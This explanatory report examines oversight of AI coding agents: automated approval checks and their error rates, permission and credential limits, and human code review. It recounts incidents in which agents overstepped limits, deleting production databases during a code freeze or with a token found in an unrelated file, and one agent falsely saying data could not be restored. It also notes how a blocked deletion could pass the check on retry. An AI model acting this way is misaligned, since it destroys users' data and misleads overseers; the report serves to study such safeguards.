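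The table also suggests that more capacity can matter as much as better selection. With C at 25, sending the safest share lets 42% of the danger through. Doubling C to 50 and sending everything lets 39% through. A team might get a similar benefit by splitting the requests between two people. The model's guard can only allow an action or ask about it. A guard that could also refuse the worst actions would stop some of the danger without using anyone's attention.

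Turan also questions whether "dangerous" has a single correct meaning. Three language models, prompted to act as a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer, labelled the same 125 actions. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 of them safe, and the cautious one labelled 45 safe. Agreement among the three was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Human reviewers might agree more or less, but any error rate for an approval check depends partly on who decided which actions it should have blocked.

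### When developers want to be asked

Surveys also suggest that developers prefer fewer, better-timed requests. For *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 people who use coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to ask only when something risky or unexpected happened. Their most common worries were subtle bugs that pass review (13 people), losing their own understanding of the code (12) and security vulnerabilities (10). Approving commands one at a time does little to address the first two. Shukla and colleagues also cite a study of 48 people by Zhou and colleagues, in which 81% preferred checkpoints along the way to a single confirmation at the end. Both studies report preferences, and neither shows that milestone checks catch more mistakes.

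Hedwig is a coding agent that learns when to ask a developer for approval. The developer can set fixed rules, such as never writing to the production settings folder, which the program enforces regardless of what the model proposes. For other actions, a statistical model estimates whether the developer would approve, using 13 features such as the size of the change, how much it could affect and how often the developer refused similar changes before. In the demonstration, actions that score above 0.90 go ahead silently, and those between 0.20 and 0.90 go ahead but are marked for the developer to review afterwards. The agent stops and asks only when an action scores below 0.20. It asks less often in a part of the code after five approvals there, and more often after three refusals.

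Hedwig's weakness is that it learns from approvals. If a tired developer approves everything, it will treat those approvals as evidence of trust and request approval even less often. It records how carefully the developer reviews changes, which might help, but it does not yet account for whether a change can be undone.

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on 11 file changes with invented developer histories, and another AI model decided which changes called for a question. With the cautious history, Hedwig asked about all four changes that called for one and two that didn't. Claude Code, given equivalent written instructions, asked about two of the four. With the permissive history, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none. This was a single run with no human users, so it shows that the mechanism works but not that it improves safety.

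### How the automated check decides

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most prompts with an automated approval check. In the export repair, the agent can read the project and edit most of its files without a check, because the developer can see and reverse those edits later. Allow, ask and deny rules written by the user or the company apply first, but auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project generally go to the check unless a narrower rule covers them.

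Anthropic built the check in two stages. First, a model quickly allows or blocks each action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks the action, the same model reasons through the case before making a final decision. Most actions pass the quick stage, so the slower one adds little delay overall.

The check receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and most of the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that they can't lead the check to approve something. Leaving out the output keeps hostile text in a file or web page from reaching the check, but the check may then be unable to trace where a name or number came from. It would block the command to delete everything in `$EXPORT_DIR`, because the folder's location appeared only in earlier output. The agent could then try again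 with the location written out, and the check would judge the deletion by its other rules.

By default, the check stops the agent from releasing to production, migrating databases, mass-deleting cloud storage, sending sensitive data outside the company and merging a pull request that no human has approved. It allows the agent to install libraries the project already lists and push code to the project's own repository. Anthropic notes that the check initially treats only the working folder and the repositories connected to it as trusted. It may therefore block a harmless upload to a company's own cloud storage until the company adds that storage to the settings.

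Software updates can change these defaults. In March, the list of blocked actions included pushing directly to the main branch. By September, the check allowed these pushes unless their content broke another rule, although a repository's own branch protection could still stop them. A company that relies on the defaults lets the vendor decide which actions need a person's approval.

Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent to wait for a review before deploying. The check then blocks deployment until the user lifts the limit. But the check finds the limit by rereading the conversation each time, so the limit may be lost if the program shortens a long conversation and drops that message. For limits that must always apply, Anthropic recommends an enforced limit called a deny rule.

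When the check blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer route. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the approval prompts return. Approving the next action resumes auto mode. In March, Anthropic said that the program would end the run at this point if nobody was available to approve the action. According to its September documentation, the program instead refuses the action and lets the agent continue. An agent working overnight could therefore reach the limit without anyone being notified.

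The check screens for unauthorised or dangerous actions, so it won't detect most ordinary errors in the code. If a mistaken query put another customer's data in the repaired export, the edit would go through unchecked and someone would have to find the mistake in testing or code review.

### How often the check is wrong

Anthropic has published error rates from several different tests:

| Published | What the check had to judge | Error rate |
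|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| March 2026 | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | Missed 17% |
| March 2026 | 1,000 generated attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
| August 2026 | The 1,053 planted commands | Missed 11% |
| August 2026 | Artificial attacks from the safety company Apollo Research | Missed 7%, down from 12% before improvements |

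The quick stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overreaching ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 20 but raised the miss rate to 17%. Anthropic accepted the extra misses so that developers would be interrupted less often.

A false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action gives roughly a 15% chance of at least one false alarm in a typical session of about 40 actions. The payroll company Gusto found that the check blocked something in about 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the check works. False alarms alone could produce that figure if the sessions were long enough, so it doesn't show how many dangerous actions the check stopped at Gusto. False alarms are less disruptive with an automated check than with a human reviewer, because the agent usually finds another way without involving anyone.

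In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent might overwrite the branch's history. The check could treat the instruction as permission even though the user never mentioned overwriting anything. It could also treat one earlier approval as permission for a similar action later. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the check's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

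This helps explain why the rates differ, since an obviously dangerous command that nobody asked for is easier to block than an overreaching action that resembles the user's request. The tests also used different versions of the check, because Anthropic added rules and information about the project between March and August. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Those cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed.

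In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs tested three recent Claude models in auto mode against instructions hidden in web pages and files, and none of 720 attack attempts succeeded. This result is limited evidence that the check itself works, because the models resisted nearly all attacks without it. With every permission check turned off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest models on average.

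### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from users who had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each harmful action for severity, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. A severity score of 7 meant serious damage to production, such as deleting rows from a live database. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent took a harmful action that scored at least 7 for severity and that the user had not explicitly requested.

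Unlike the experiment, this comparison uses real work, but it counts only flagged sessions. Suppose, as an invented example, that the safety systems flag 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because agents in auto mode work for longer. The published percentages would then mean about six seriously harmful sessions per 10,000 with manual approval and seven with auto mode. If the systems flagged both kinds at the same rate, auto mode would be much safer. Anthropic does not give these flagging rates, so either mode could be safer overall.

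The users also chose their own mode. Auto mode was still in preview during those months, and people who turned it on may have been more skilled or may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Either would make manual approval look worse than it is. Assigning the mode at random would remove this problem, but a fair comparison would also have to count harm in all sessions, not only the flagged ones.

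### Auto mode as the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March as a preview for companies on the Team plan. Anthropic made it available to everyone on 10 July. From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or company had chosen another setting. Enterprise customers still had to turn it on themselves. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Sessions started by a script or configured for US health-privacy rules still began in Manual mode. In late October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

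Developers can switch back to Manual mode for one session or for all of them. Administrators can choose the starting mode for the whole company, but staff in terminal sessions can still switch to auto mode unless an administrator disables it in the company's managed settings. Anthropic can also turn auto mode off remotely, in which case sessions start in Manual mode.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production. It wrote in March that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement" for careful human review of critical infrastructure, and that someone who already reviews every action carefully might be less safe with it. Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands in its experiment, but they were answering a stream of prompts about a project that wasn't theirs. An engineer who reviews one database migration, knows the system and has time to read the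 change is in a much better position, although the experiment did not test how much more that engineer would catch.

A company can follow this advice without giving up auto mode by writing ask rules, which force an approval prompt for particular commands. The automated check blocks production releases by default, but it may let one through if it wrongly classifies something the user said as permission. With an ask rule for the release command, the agent in an interactive session has to wait for a person to approve every release.

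## Limits built into accounts, credentials and environments

An ask rule makes the agent wait for a person's approval, but that person may still approve the wrong command. A company can instead make the harmful action impossible for the agent, so nobody has to catch it in time. An instruction to leave the production database alone works only if the agent follows it, but the database checks the account's permissions on every request and rejects any change they don't allow.

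### A code freeze that nothing enforced

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and hosts software from plain-language requests. He declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and, according to SaaStr, warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent kept making changes and deleted the production database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

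The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. But the rollback worked when he tried it, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The agent also said it had panicked when its queries returned nothing. This is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can give a plausible reason for its behaviour that isn't the real cause. A clearer problem is that Replit used one database for both development and the live app, so commands the agent ran while building could reach live data.

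Removing the agent's right to change live data would have prevented the loss, with or without a freeze. Locking the shared branch would not have, because a command sent straight to a database doesn't pass through the code repository. According to Fortune (2025), Replit's chief executive wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, and announced better rollbacks and a planning-only mode for the agent. SaaStr welcomed the separation but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

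In *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) reviewed 142 studies and concluded that most proposed defences for coding agents rely on the model's judgement. They list enforceable limits on an agent's authority among eleven open research challenges. Engineers have used such limits for years on people and ordinary programs, but that experience doesn't show how often the limits stop an agent that looks for a way around them.

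### What each limit checks

An isolated environment is a temporary machine that holds only what the task needs. For the export repair, that might be a copy of the code and a database of made-up customers, with no production passwords. The environment's firewall checks each network connection as the agent opens it and blocks any address not on the permitted list. It usually can't determine whether data going to a permitted address should leave. Isolation ends if someone copies a production password into the environment.

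Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that a program presents to a service. Under the principle of least privilege, each credential carries only the rights that its task needs. The service checks those rights before it acts on a request and returns an error if the request exceeds them. This check doesn't cover whether a permitted action is sensible. In many databases, for example, an account with permission to delete one row of a table can delete every row.

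Some production work requires little write access. The team that runs the servers for Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon Web Services, uses an agent to diagnose production alarms. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, reports that 96.9% of that agent's tool calls only read data and that the team can put controls on the rest. Read access can still expose customers' data.

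Developers often run an agent under their own account, so a service can't tell the two apart. If the agent has its own account, the service can check which account is making each request and refuse the agent actions that it allows the developer. The company can also shut off the agent without locking out the developer. But the check doesn't establish who instructed the agent or what they meant. If the agent finds the developer's key in a file and uses it, the service will treat the agent as the developer.

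Protected branches enforce the merge gate. The code host checks each attempted push or merge against the gate's conditions and rejects any change that doesn't meet them. A rejected change stays on the agent's own branch, where the agent can correct it. The host can count approvals but can't verify that the reviewer read the code.

Policy as code limits changes to infrastructure by checking them against a company's rules. Many teams describe their servers, networks and databases in files, and a tool such as Terraform makes the real systems match. Terraform first produces a plan of what it would create, alter or delete. A separate program then checks the plan and stops Terraform from applying it if it breaks a rule. The program can't determine whether a permitted change is a good idea, and it doesn't check commands that someone runs outside this process. To prevent those commands from changing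 production, a team can give write access only to the account that applies checked plans.

### A policy for two databases

Suppose a company decides that its agent may change the test database, may propose a change to the production database, and may delete neither:

| Action | Test database | Production database |
|---|---|---|
| Change | The agent does it directly | The agent submits a proposal and a person decides |
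| Delete | Refused | Refused |

To fix the export button, the agent needs a new column that records when each customer last exported a file. It adds the column to the test database and runs its tests. For production, it submits the same change as a proposal. The policy program checks the proposal for deletions, finds none and passes it to a person. If that person approves, a separate deployment account adds the column. If the agent had proposed replacing the whole database, the program would have rejected the proposal before anyone had to read it. If the agent tried to delete the production database directly, the database service would block the request because the agent's account doesn't have permission to delete it.

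The company has to define "delete" carefully. Terraform sometimes changes a database by deleting it and creating a new, empty one, so the policy must count a replacement as a deletion. Removing a column or emptying a table also destroys data, although the database remains. If the policy treats these as ordinary changes, the person who approves the proposal is the only protection. The company also needs a rule for actions the policy doesn't mention. Refusing them is safer than allowing them, because someone who needs the action will notice and ask.

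Replit's *Development and production databases* describes the similar arrangement that the company now uses. The agent can change the development database but can access production data only through a read-only copy. Changes to the database's structure reach production when the user publishes the app. Replit flags those that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a migrated copy, and applies the changes only after the user approves them. A user who renames a column but doesn't confirm the rename when Replit asks will lose the data in it. Replit therefore leaves some destructive decisions to users who may have little programming experience. Replit also warns that some older apps may still share one database between development and production.

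### The AWS Cost Explorer interruption

In December 2025, an interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times published an account of the cause in February 2026, and Amazon disputed it the next day.

Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours, and Amazon wrote an internal review of it, according to The Decoder's summary of the report. A senior AWS employee said that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". The outages included an earlier one that, according to three employees, involved Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools (Jacobs, *Amazon says AWS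 AI tools were involved in two outages*).

Amazon attributed the December interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, did not affect computing, storage or databases, and led to no customer inquiries. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer was using a role (a set of access rights) with "broader permissions than expected". The spokesperson also said that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before any action. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false", and later told GeekWire that this event had happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

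Both accounts describe an interruption to one cost-tracking service that involved an engineer using an AI tool. Amazon accepted that AI tools were involved but called this a coincidence. It described the interruption as brief but didn't say how long it lasted. It also neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment, as TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out.

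If Kiro did delete the environment, the interruption had two causes. The agent chose the deletion ("agent error"), and the engineer's role permitted it ("user error"). Either a narrower role or a more cautious agent would have prevented the deletion. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script could have misused the same role, which is a good reason to narrow it. But the agent still matters, because an engineer might have hesitated to delete a live environment to solve a smaller problem, and the same excess permissions are more dangerous when whoever holds them is more likely to misuse them.

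Amazon's explanation also does not cover what happened to Kiro's request for authorisation. Someone may have turned the requests off, which would be a problem with who can change the settings. Or the engineer may have approved the deletion, which would mean the approval prompt failed.

Amazon then made peer review mandatory for production access and, according to Jacobs, added staff training. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the requirement covers access for an agent. The value of the review depends on what the peer checks. A colleague who approves an engineer's access for the afternoon has not checked the command that an agent runs an hour later, and may not notice that the role carries more permissions than either of them expects. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally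 not be able to run commands in production at all.

### Two deletions in 2026

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software runs car rental businesses (Live Science, *'I violated every principle I was given'*). The agent was working in staging, a rehearsal copy of the live system, when it hit a problem with its credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes that the agent found a token in an unrelated file and used it to send a single request to the hosting company, Railway. The request deleted the production data and the backups stored with it.

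The agent had a written rule against running destructive commands that the user had not requested. As Crane quotes it, the rule mentions only commands in git, the tool that tracks versions of code, so read literally it would not cover cloud storage. A better-worded rule would have covered it, but Railway would still have accepted the request.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says that Railway's tokens had no narrower scopes. Giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that users could restrict a token to one project or even one environment, but that the process did not make this option obvious. A token restricted to staging would have prevented the deletion, but a token for managing production domains has to work in production. Apart from a sign-in method for outside apps, the token types Abdelwahab lists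 restrict where a token works, not which operations it allows. It would have been safest to run the agent in an isolated environment that did not contain the token.

Railway's website already delayed such deletions by 48 hours, but a request sent by a program took effect at once. Railway has since added the delay to those requests too. An agent could still request a deletion, but a person who noticed in time could cancel it. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Railway eventually recovered PocketOS's data, apparently in full. Until then, PocketOS had only a three-month-old backup, and rental businesses could not find the bookings of customers who were arriving.

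*How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes how, two months earlier, Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata) lost the database behind an online course platform. He was using Claude Code to set up a new website. The agent advised him to keep the site's infrastructure separate from the course platform's, but he combined them to save perhaps $5–10 a month. He had also moved to a new computer without the state file, in which Terraform records the systems it manages, so Terraform began creating duplicates of existing systems.

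Grigorev asked the agent to remove only the duplicates. The agent unpacked an archive containing the old state file, then ran Terraform's destroy command on everything the file listed, which was the real platform. Grigorev saw the agent announce the command and let it continue, because using Terraform to remove what Terraform had created sounded logical. The database held two and a half years of course submissions, and its automatic backups disappeared with it. AWS restored the database 24 hours later from a copy Grigorev could not see.

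A separate cloud account for the new site, with credentials that worked only there, would have kept the agent from accessing the platform. A policy against deleting databases would have helped only if the agent had been unable to run Terraform outside the process that enforced it. Grigorev afterwards turned on deletion protection, which blocks deletion of a database until someone turns it off. That would have stopped this command from deleting the database, though probably not the servers and network around it.

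More capable models haven't ended such mistakes. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 confused a production environment with a test one and destroyed a database, and that backups saved only part of the data. All of these cases became public because something went wrong. Companies have little reason to announce an attempted deletion that an access check blocked, so the cases show which limits were missing but not how often such limits work.

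### Who may change the limits

Grigorev notes that anyone with the right access can switch off deletion protection with a command. An agent with that access can do so and then delete the database. A limit is therefore reliable only if the agent cannot change it on its own. An agent that edits infrastructure files might give its own role more permissions in the same pull request that repairs the export button. To prevent this, the company can keep its policy rules, firewall lists and role definitions where the agent's account cannot write, or require a particular person to approve any change to them.

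Someone responsible for the database is better placed to decide whether to loosen a limit on an agent than the developer waiting for the agent to finish, who gains most from loosening it. Railway, for instance, lets administrators restrict an environment so that other staff can still trigger deployments but can't see its settings or stored secrets. Replit lets users turn on editing of production data by hand. In a one-person company, the same person holds every right but can still keep the administrator's login on a device the agent never uses.

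The company should also test the limits it sets, because people can be wrong about what an account can do. Amazon's engineer had broader permissions than expected, and Crane did not know that a token for web domains could delete his database. A team can use the agent's account to attempt each forbidden action on a disposable copy of the system that has the same access rules. If an action succeeds, the team has found a mistake in the limits without damaging the real system.

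### Asking for an exception

Strict limits will sometimes block necessary work. Suppose the broken export has also corrupted 300 customer records, and the agent needs to correct them in production that night. If permission takes three days, the developer may lend the agent their own login or create a powerful token and forget to remove it. Either would bypass the limit without leaving a clear record. Abdelwahab says "the path of least resistance" gave the PocketOS token more access than the work required, and slow approval creates the same temptation.

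A quick request could name the table, the change, the reason and how long the access should last. Another on-call engineer could then grant the agent a one-hour credential to update that table. The system would record who made the request, who approved it and what the agent did. SaaStr likewise recommends that agents get production access only through explicit, temporary authorisation with a full record. The agent can draft the request, but a person should decide whether to send it, because a blocked agent may ask for whatever would remove the block.

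In an emergency, the company can let the on-call engineer take access immediately and have a colleague review it the next morning. If developers keep requesting the same exception, the company should consider changing the permanent rule as part of maintaining its limits.

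## Human review of code written by agents

In code review, a developer other than the author reads a proposed change, comments on particular lines, and then approves it or asks for revisions. A reviewer who knows what a customer's file should contain may notice that an agent's fix puts another customer's orders in it. Limits on the agent's account won't catch this kind of error.

### What review is for

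Michael Fagan formalised code inspection at IBM in 1976 as a series of stages that could take up to 3% of a project's effort. Most teams now use a lighter version built around the pull request. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) cites research in which developers at large organisations still spent 10–15% of their working hours on review and often waited more than a day for useful feedback.

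A review that finds no defects can still be useful, because reviewers also enforce a project's conventions, pass on knowledge to colleagues, and keep up with how the code is changing. Someone who reviews the export repair learns how the export works and can fix it when the author is away. If several people can fix each part of the code, the team owns the code in common.

Code review may be worse at finding serious defects than its reputation suggests. Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird studied it at Microsoft and found that most comments concerned style, small improvements and questions about intent. Another study at Microsoft concluded that reviews did not catch deep errors in logic. Counting comments leaves out the errors that developers avoid because they know a colleague will read their code. This effect may be weaker when agents write the code, because the developer who requested a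 change may not have read it before sending it to a reviewer.

### More code than people can read

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double engineers' output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company put no cap on its developers' use of AI tools, so the conditions were unusually favourable.

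He and colleagues used a staggered difference-in-differences design because early adopters of AI were already much more productive, so comparing them directly with developers who didn't use it would have been misleading. The design compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then removes the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. It is "staggered" because developers started at different times. In an invented example, a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after starting, while those colleagues go from 20 to 22. The developer's output grew by a factor of 1.3 and the colleagues' by 1.1, so the estimated effect of AI is 1.3 / 1.1, an increase of about 18%.

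The researchers' preferred version of the basic model is:

log(yᵢₜ) = αᵢ + β × Adoptedᵢₜ + δₜ + εᵢₜ

yᵢₜ is the number of pull requests that developer i opened in month t, αᵢ is that developer's usual level, and δₜ is the effect of anything that affected everyone that month. Adoptedᵢₜ is 1 in months when the developer used AI and 0 otherwise, and εᵢₜ is the remaining variation. AI use multiplies output by e to the power β. The estimate is causal only if adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues. Adopters' output showed no upward trend before they started using AI, which supports this assumption, but some may have changed how they worked in the same month for another reason.

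Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, the tenth month after the announcement, which gave reviewers more code to deal with. It's less certain how much of this increase AI caused. In a model that included each developer's accumulated use of AI, output rose about 12% at adoption and was 46% higher at the level of use reached by April 2026. Estimates of the average effect after adoption ranged from 14% to 42% depending on the method, and the two lowest could plausibly be due to chance.

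The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. That left about twice as many pull requests per reviewer, and the company relied increasingly on automated review:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
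| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Reviews with a written comment accounted for most of the decline. When a reviewer approves without commenting, the record doesn't show whether they read the code carefully or not at all.

These percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 before the target, the company later had about 310. Based on those percentages, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Late in the study, the company also began approving some changes automatically.

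Public projects may have moved in the opposite direction. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, examined agents' pull requests on GitHub. The share merged without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, similar to the rate for code written by people. However, for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if they don't, as under GitHub's rule for Copilot.

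### Why flat revert rates are weak evidence of quality

At the company with the doubling target, reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. If thinner review had let many more defects through, developers might have had to undo more of their work. He and colleagues interpret the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out other downsides.

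The number of failures can grow even when the failure rate is stable. The researchers estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4 times while all pull requests per developer rose 1.8 times, so developers were undoing more changes but a smaller share of the total. The overall rate could also stay flat while important changes failed more often, if many of the additional pull requests were low-risk.

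Teams can also fix a defect with a further change instead of a revert, and agents make this easier. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall. Without records from the company's issue tracker, the researchers couldn't tell whether these fixed old defects or new ones. Developers who merged an AI-written change were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within 14 days than to open a new feature, but this comparison misses fixes by colleagues and defects that take longer to appear.

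Someone also has to notice a defect before anyone can revert the change that caused it. If the export button sends orders to the wrong customer only when two accounts share a company name, the team may not find out until a customer complains. Changes merged in April 2026 had almost no time to fail before the data ended. The researchers also found that AI-written pull requests were less likely to be reverts, but this measures how often they undid other changes, not how often developers later undid them. A more direct test would be to trace production incidents to the changes that caused them and check which of those changes a person had reviewed.

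### How reviewers' work has changed

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, evidently Microsoft, where three of the four authors work. Most of the 24 had heavy review loads. A survey in July and August 2026 then drew 2,590 usable responses, about 9% of the people invited. The researchers put most questions about change to a few hundred respondents who had worked as developers before AI-assisted coding:

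| Reported change | More, or agreed | Less, or disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| My review has shifted towards design and intent | 71% | 14% |
| Review feels less like mentoring | 62% | 19% |
| Changes are too large to review well | 60% | 13% |
| Review is more mentally draining | 56% | 24% |
| Keeping up with reviews is difficult | 56% | 22% |
| Authors can't explain their changes | 49% | 26% |
| My reviews are less thorough than I want | 47% | 19% |
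| Review is less useful for understanding the code | 43% | 38% |

The move towards design and intent could be an improvement. Some interviewees said that AI tools now remove small errors before they see the code, so they can ask whether a change solves the right problem. Others no longer had time to read every line. A reviewer who concentrates on design might agree that the export query belongs where the agent put it and miss that it filters on the wrong customer number. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved its original problem but would have broken the way nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team realised this only after the change was merged.

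Of the respondents, 47% said that missing context in pull request descriptions had become less common, while 20% said it had become more common. This may be because agents write a description for every change, although interviewees complained that these descriptions often leave out the reason for the change.

About 82% of respondents had used AI in their own reviews, and most respondents thought AI had improved the quality (78%) and speed (68%) of their work. But respondents who had used AI review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who hadn't. Developers with the longest queues may have been the most likely to use it, so this doesn't show that AI review causes delays. But it weakens the case that a company can clear its queue just by adopting an AI reviewer. Someone still has to check the tool's findings, and 54% of respondents said that AI comments missed some important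 issues at least half the time.

The researchers also asked which remedies had helped most. About 27% of respondents put expecting authors to review their own changes in their top two, and 26% chose giving reviewers more context about the author's intentions and decisions. The next most common choices were documenting unwritten knowledge about the code (19%), encouragement or incentives from management (16%), and making sure that a change is ready before asking for review (15%). In a separate question about AI tools, the highest-ranked option was an AI review before the human one. Less widely used remedies had less chance to score well. For example, 11% chose blocking oversized changes, but only 18% had used this or seen it used.

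In the export repair, the developer who started the agent would first read the change and deal with the AI reviewer's comments. They would then write that each file must contain only the orders of the customer who requested it, and a colleague would check the query against that requirement. This shifts work from the reviewer to the author, so some of the time the agent saved goes back into checking its code. The ratings are also opinions, and Newman and colleagues did not measure whether any of these remedies reduced the number of defects that reached production.

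### Confident people and silent defects

Asking people whether they have reviewed a change properly may not reveal what they missed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it failed the supplied tests, and a comment pointed out the fault. In the remaining two, the code passed the tests but had a silent defect, which broke a less obvious requirement or made the code fail on unusual input. Participants could read, edit and run the code, try their own examples and question the agent. They were warned in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

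Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 (79%) of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. In the first round of tasks, for example, it averaged 4.30 when they fixed the defect and 4.12 when they missed it.

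Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so five more minutes of review would not necessarily have found the other defects. They also spent 62.2% of the time not typing in the successful tasks and 42.5% in the others, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A manager who judged oversight by how busy people looked could therefore be misled.

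Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Seeing the agent fail may have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects in the task immediately after a visible failure, and only 1 of 11 when a task the agent got right came in between. These numbers are small. After the first round, participants also saw how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they resolved then rose from 28% to 51%, while their average confidence barely changed. Practice could account for part of that improvement.

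*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) cites this experiment and attributes the misses to generic checks that could not expose the defect. Opening an exported file to confirm it is no longer empty would be a generic check. Logging in as two customers and comparing their files could reveal that one customer's file contains the other's orders.

The experiment differs from review at work in several ways. Participants checked code from an agent they had directed themselves, and no colleague took a second look. They also didn't know the software as well as a team member would. But four of the six tasks contained a defect, which gave participants more reason for suspicion than most developers have. No group checked code written by people, so the results don't show that agents' defects are harder to find.

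### The argument for ending mandatory review

Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, concludes that companies should stop requiring people to review most code. He argues that reviewers approve an agent's code because it looks right and passes its tests, and because checking it thoroughly would take too long. Their approval gives false reassurance, and waiting for it uses up much of the time the agent saved.

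An independent agent could review the code instead of a person. It could read the whole file, its tests and its history, fix the problems it finds, and write an explanation for the rest of the team. Monperrus argues that as these agents improve, they leave fewer defects for people to find, while a person's time costs as much as before. The cost of mandatory human review would then exceed its benefit for most new features, bug fixes and library updates. People would still decide on high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code that a named person must answer for, and any change that a reviewing agent marks as uncertain.

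Newman and colleagues quote a rule that StrongDM, a software company, gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." As written, the rule makes no exception for risky changes. Newman and colleagues also cite guidelines from Debian, a volunteer-run operating system project, and the security organisation OWASP that require human review of every pull request.

### Shared blind spots

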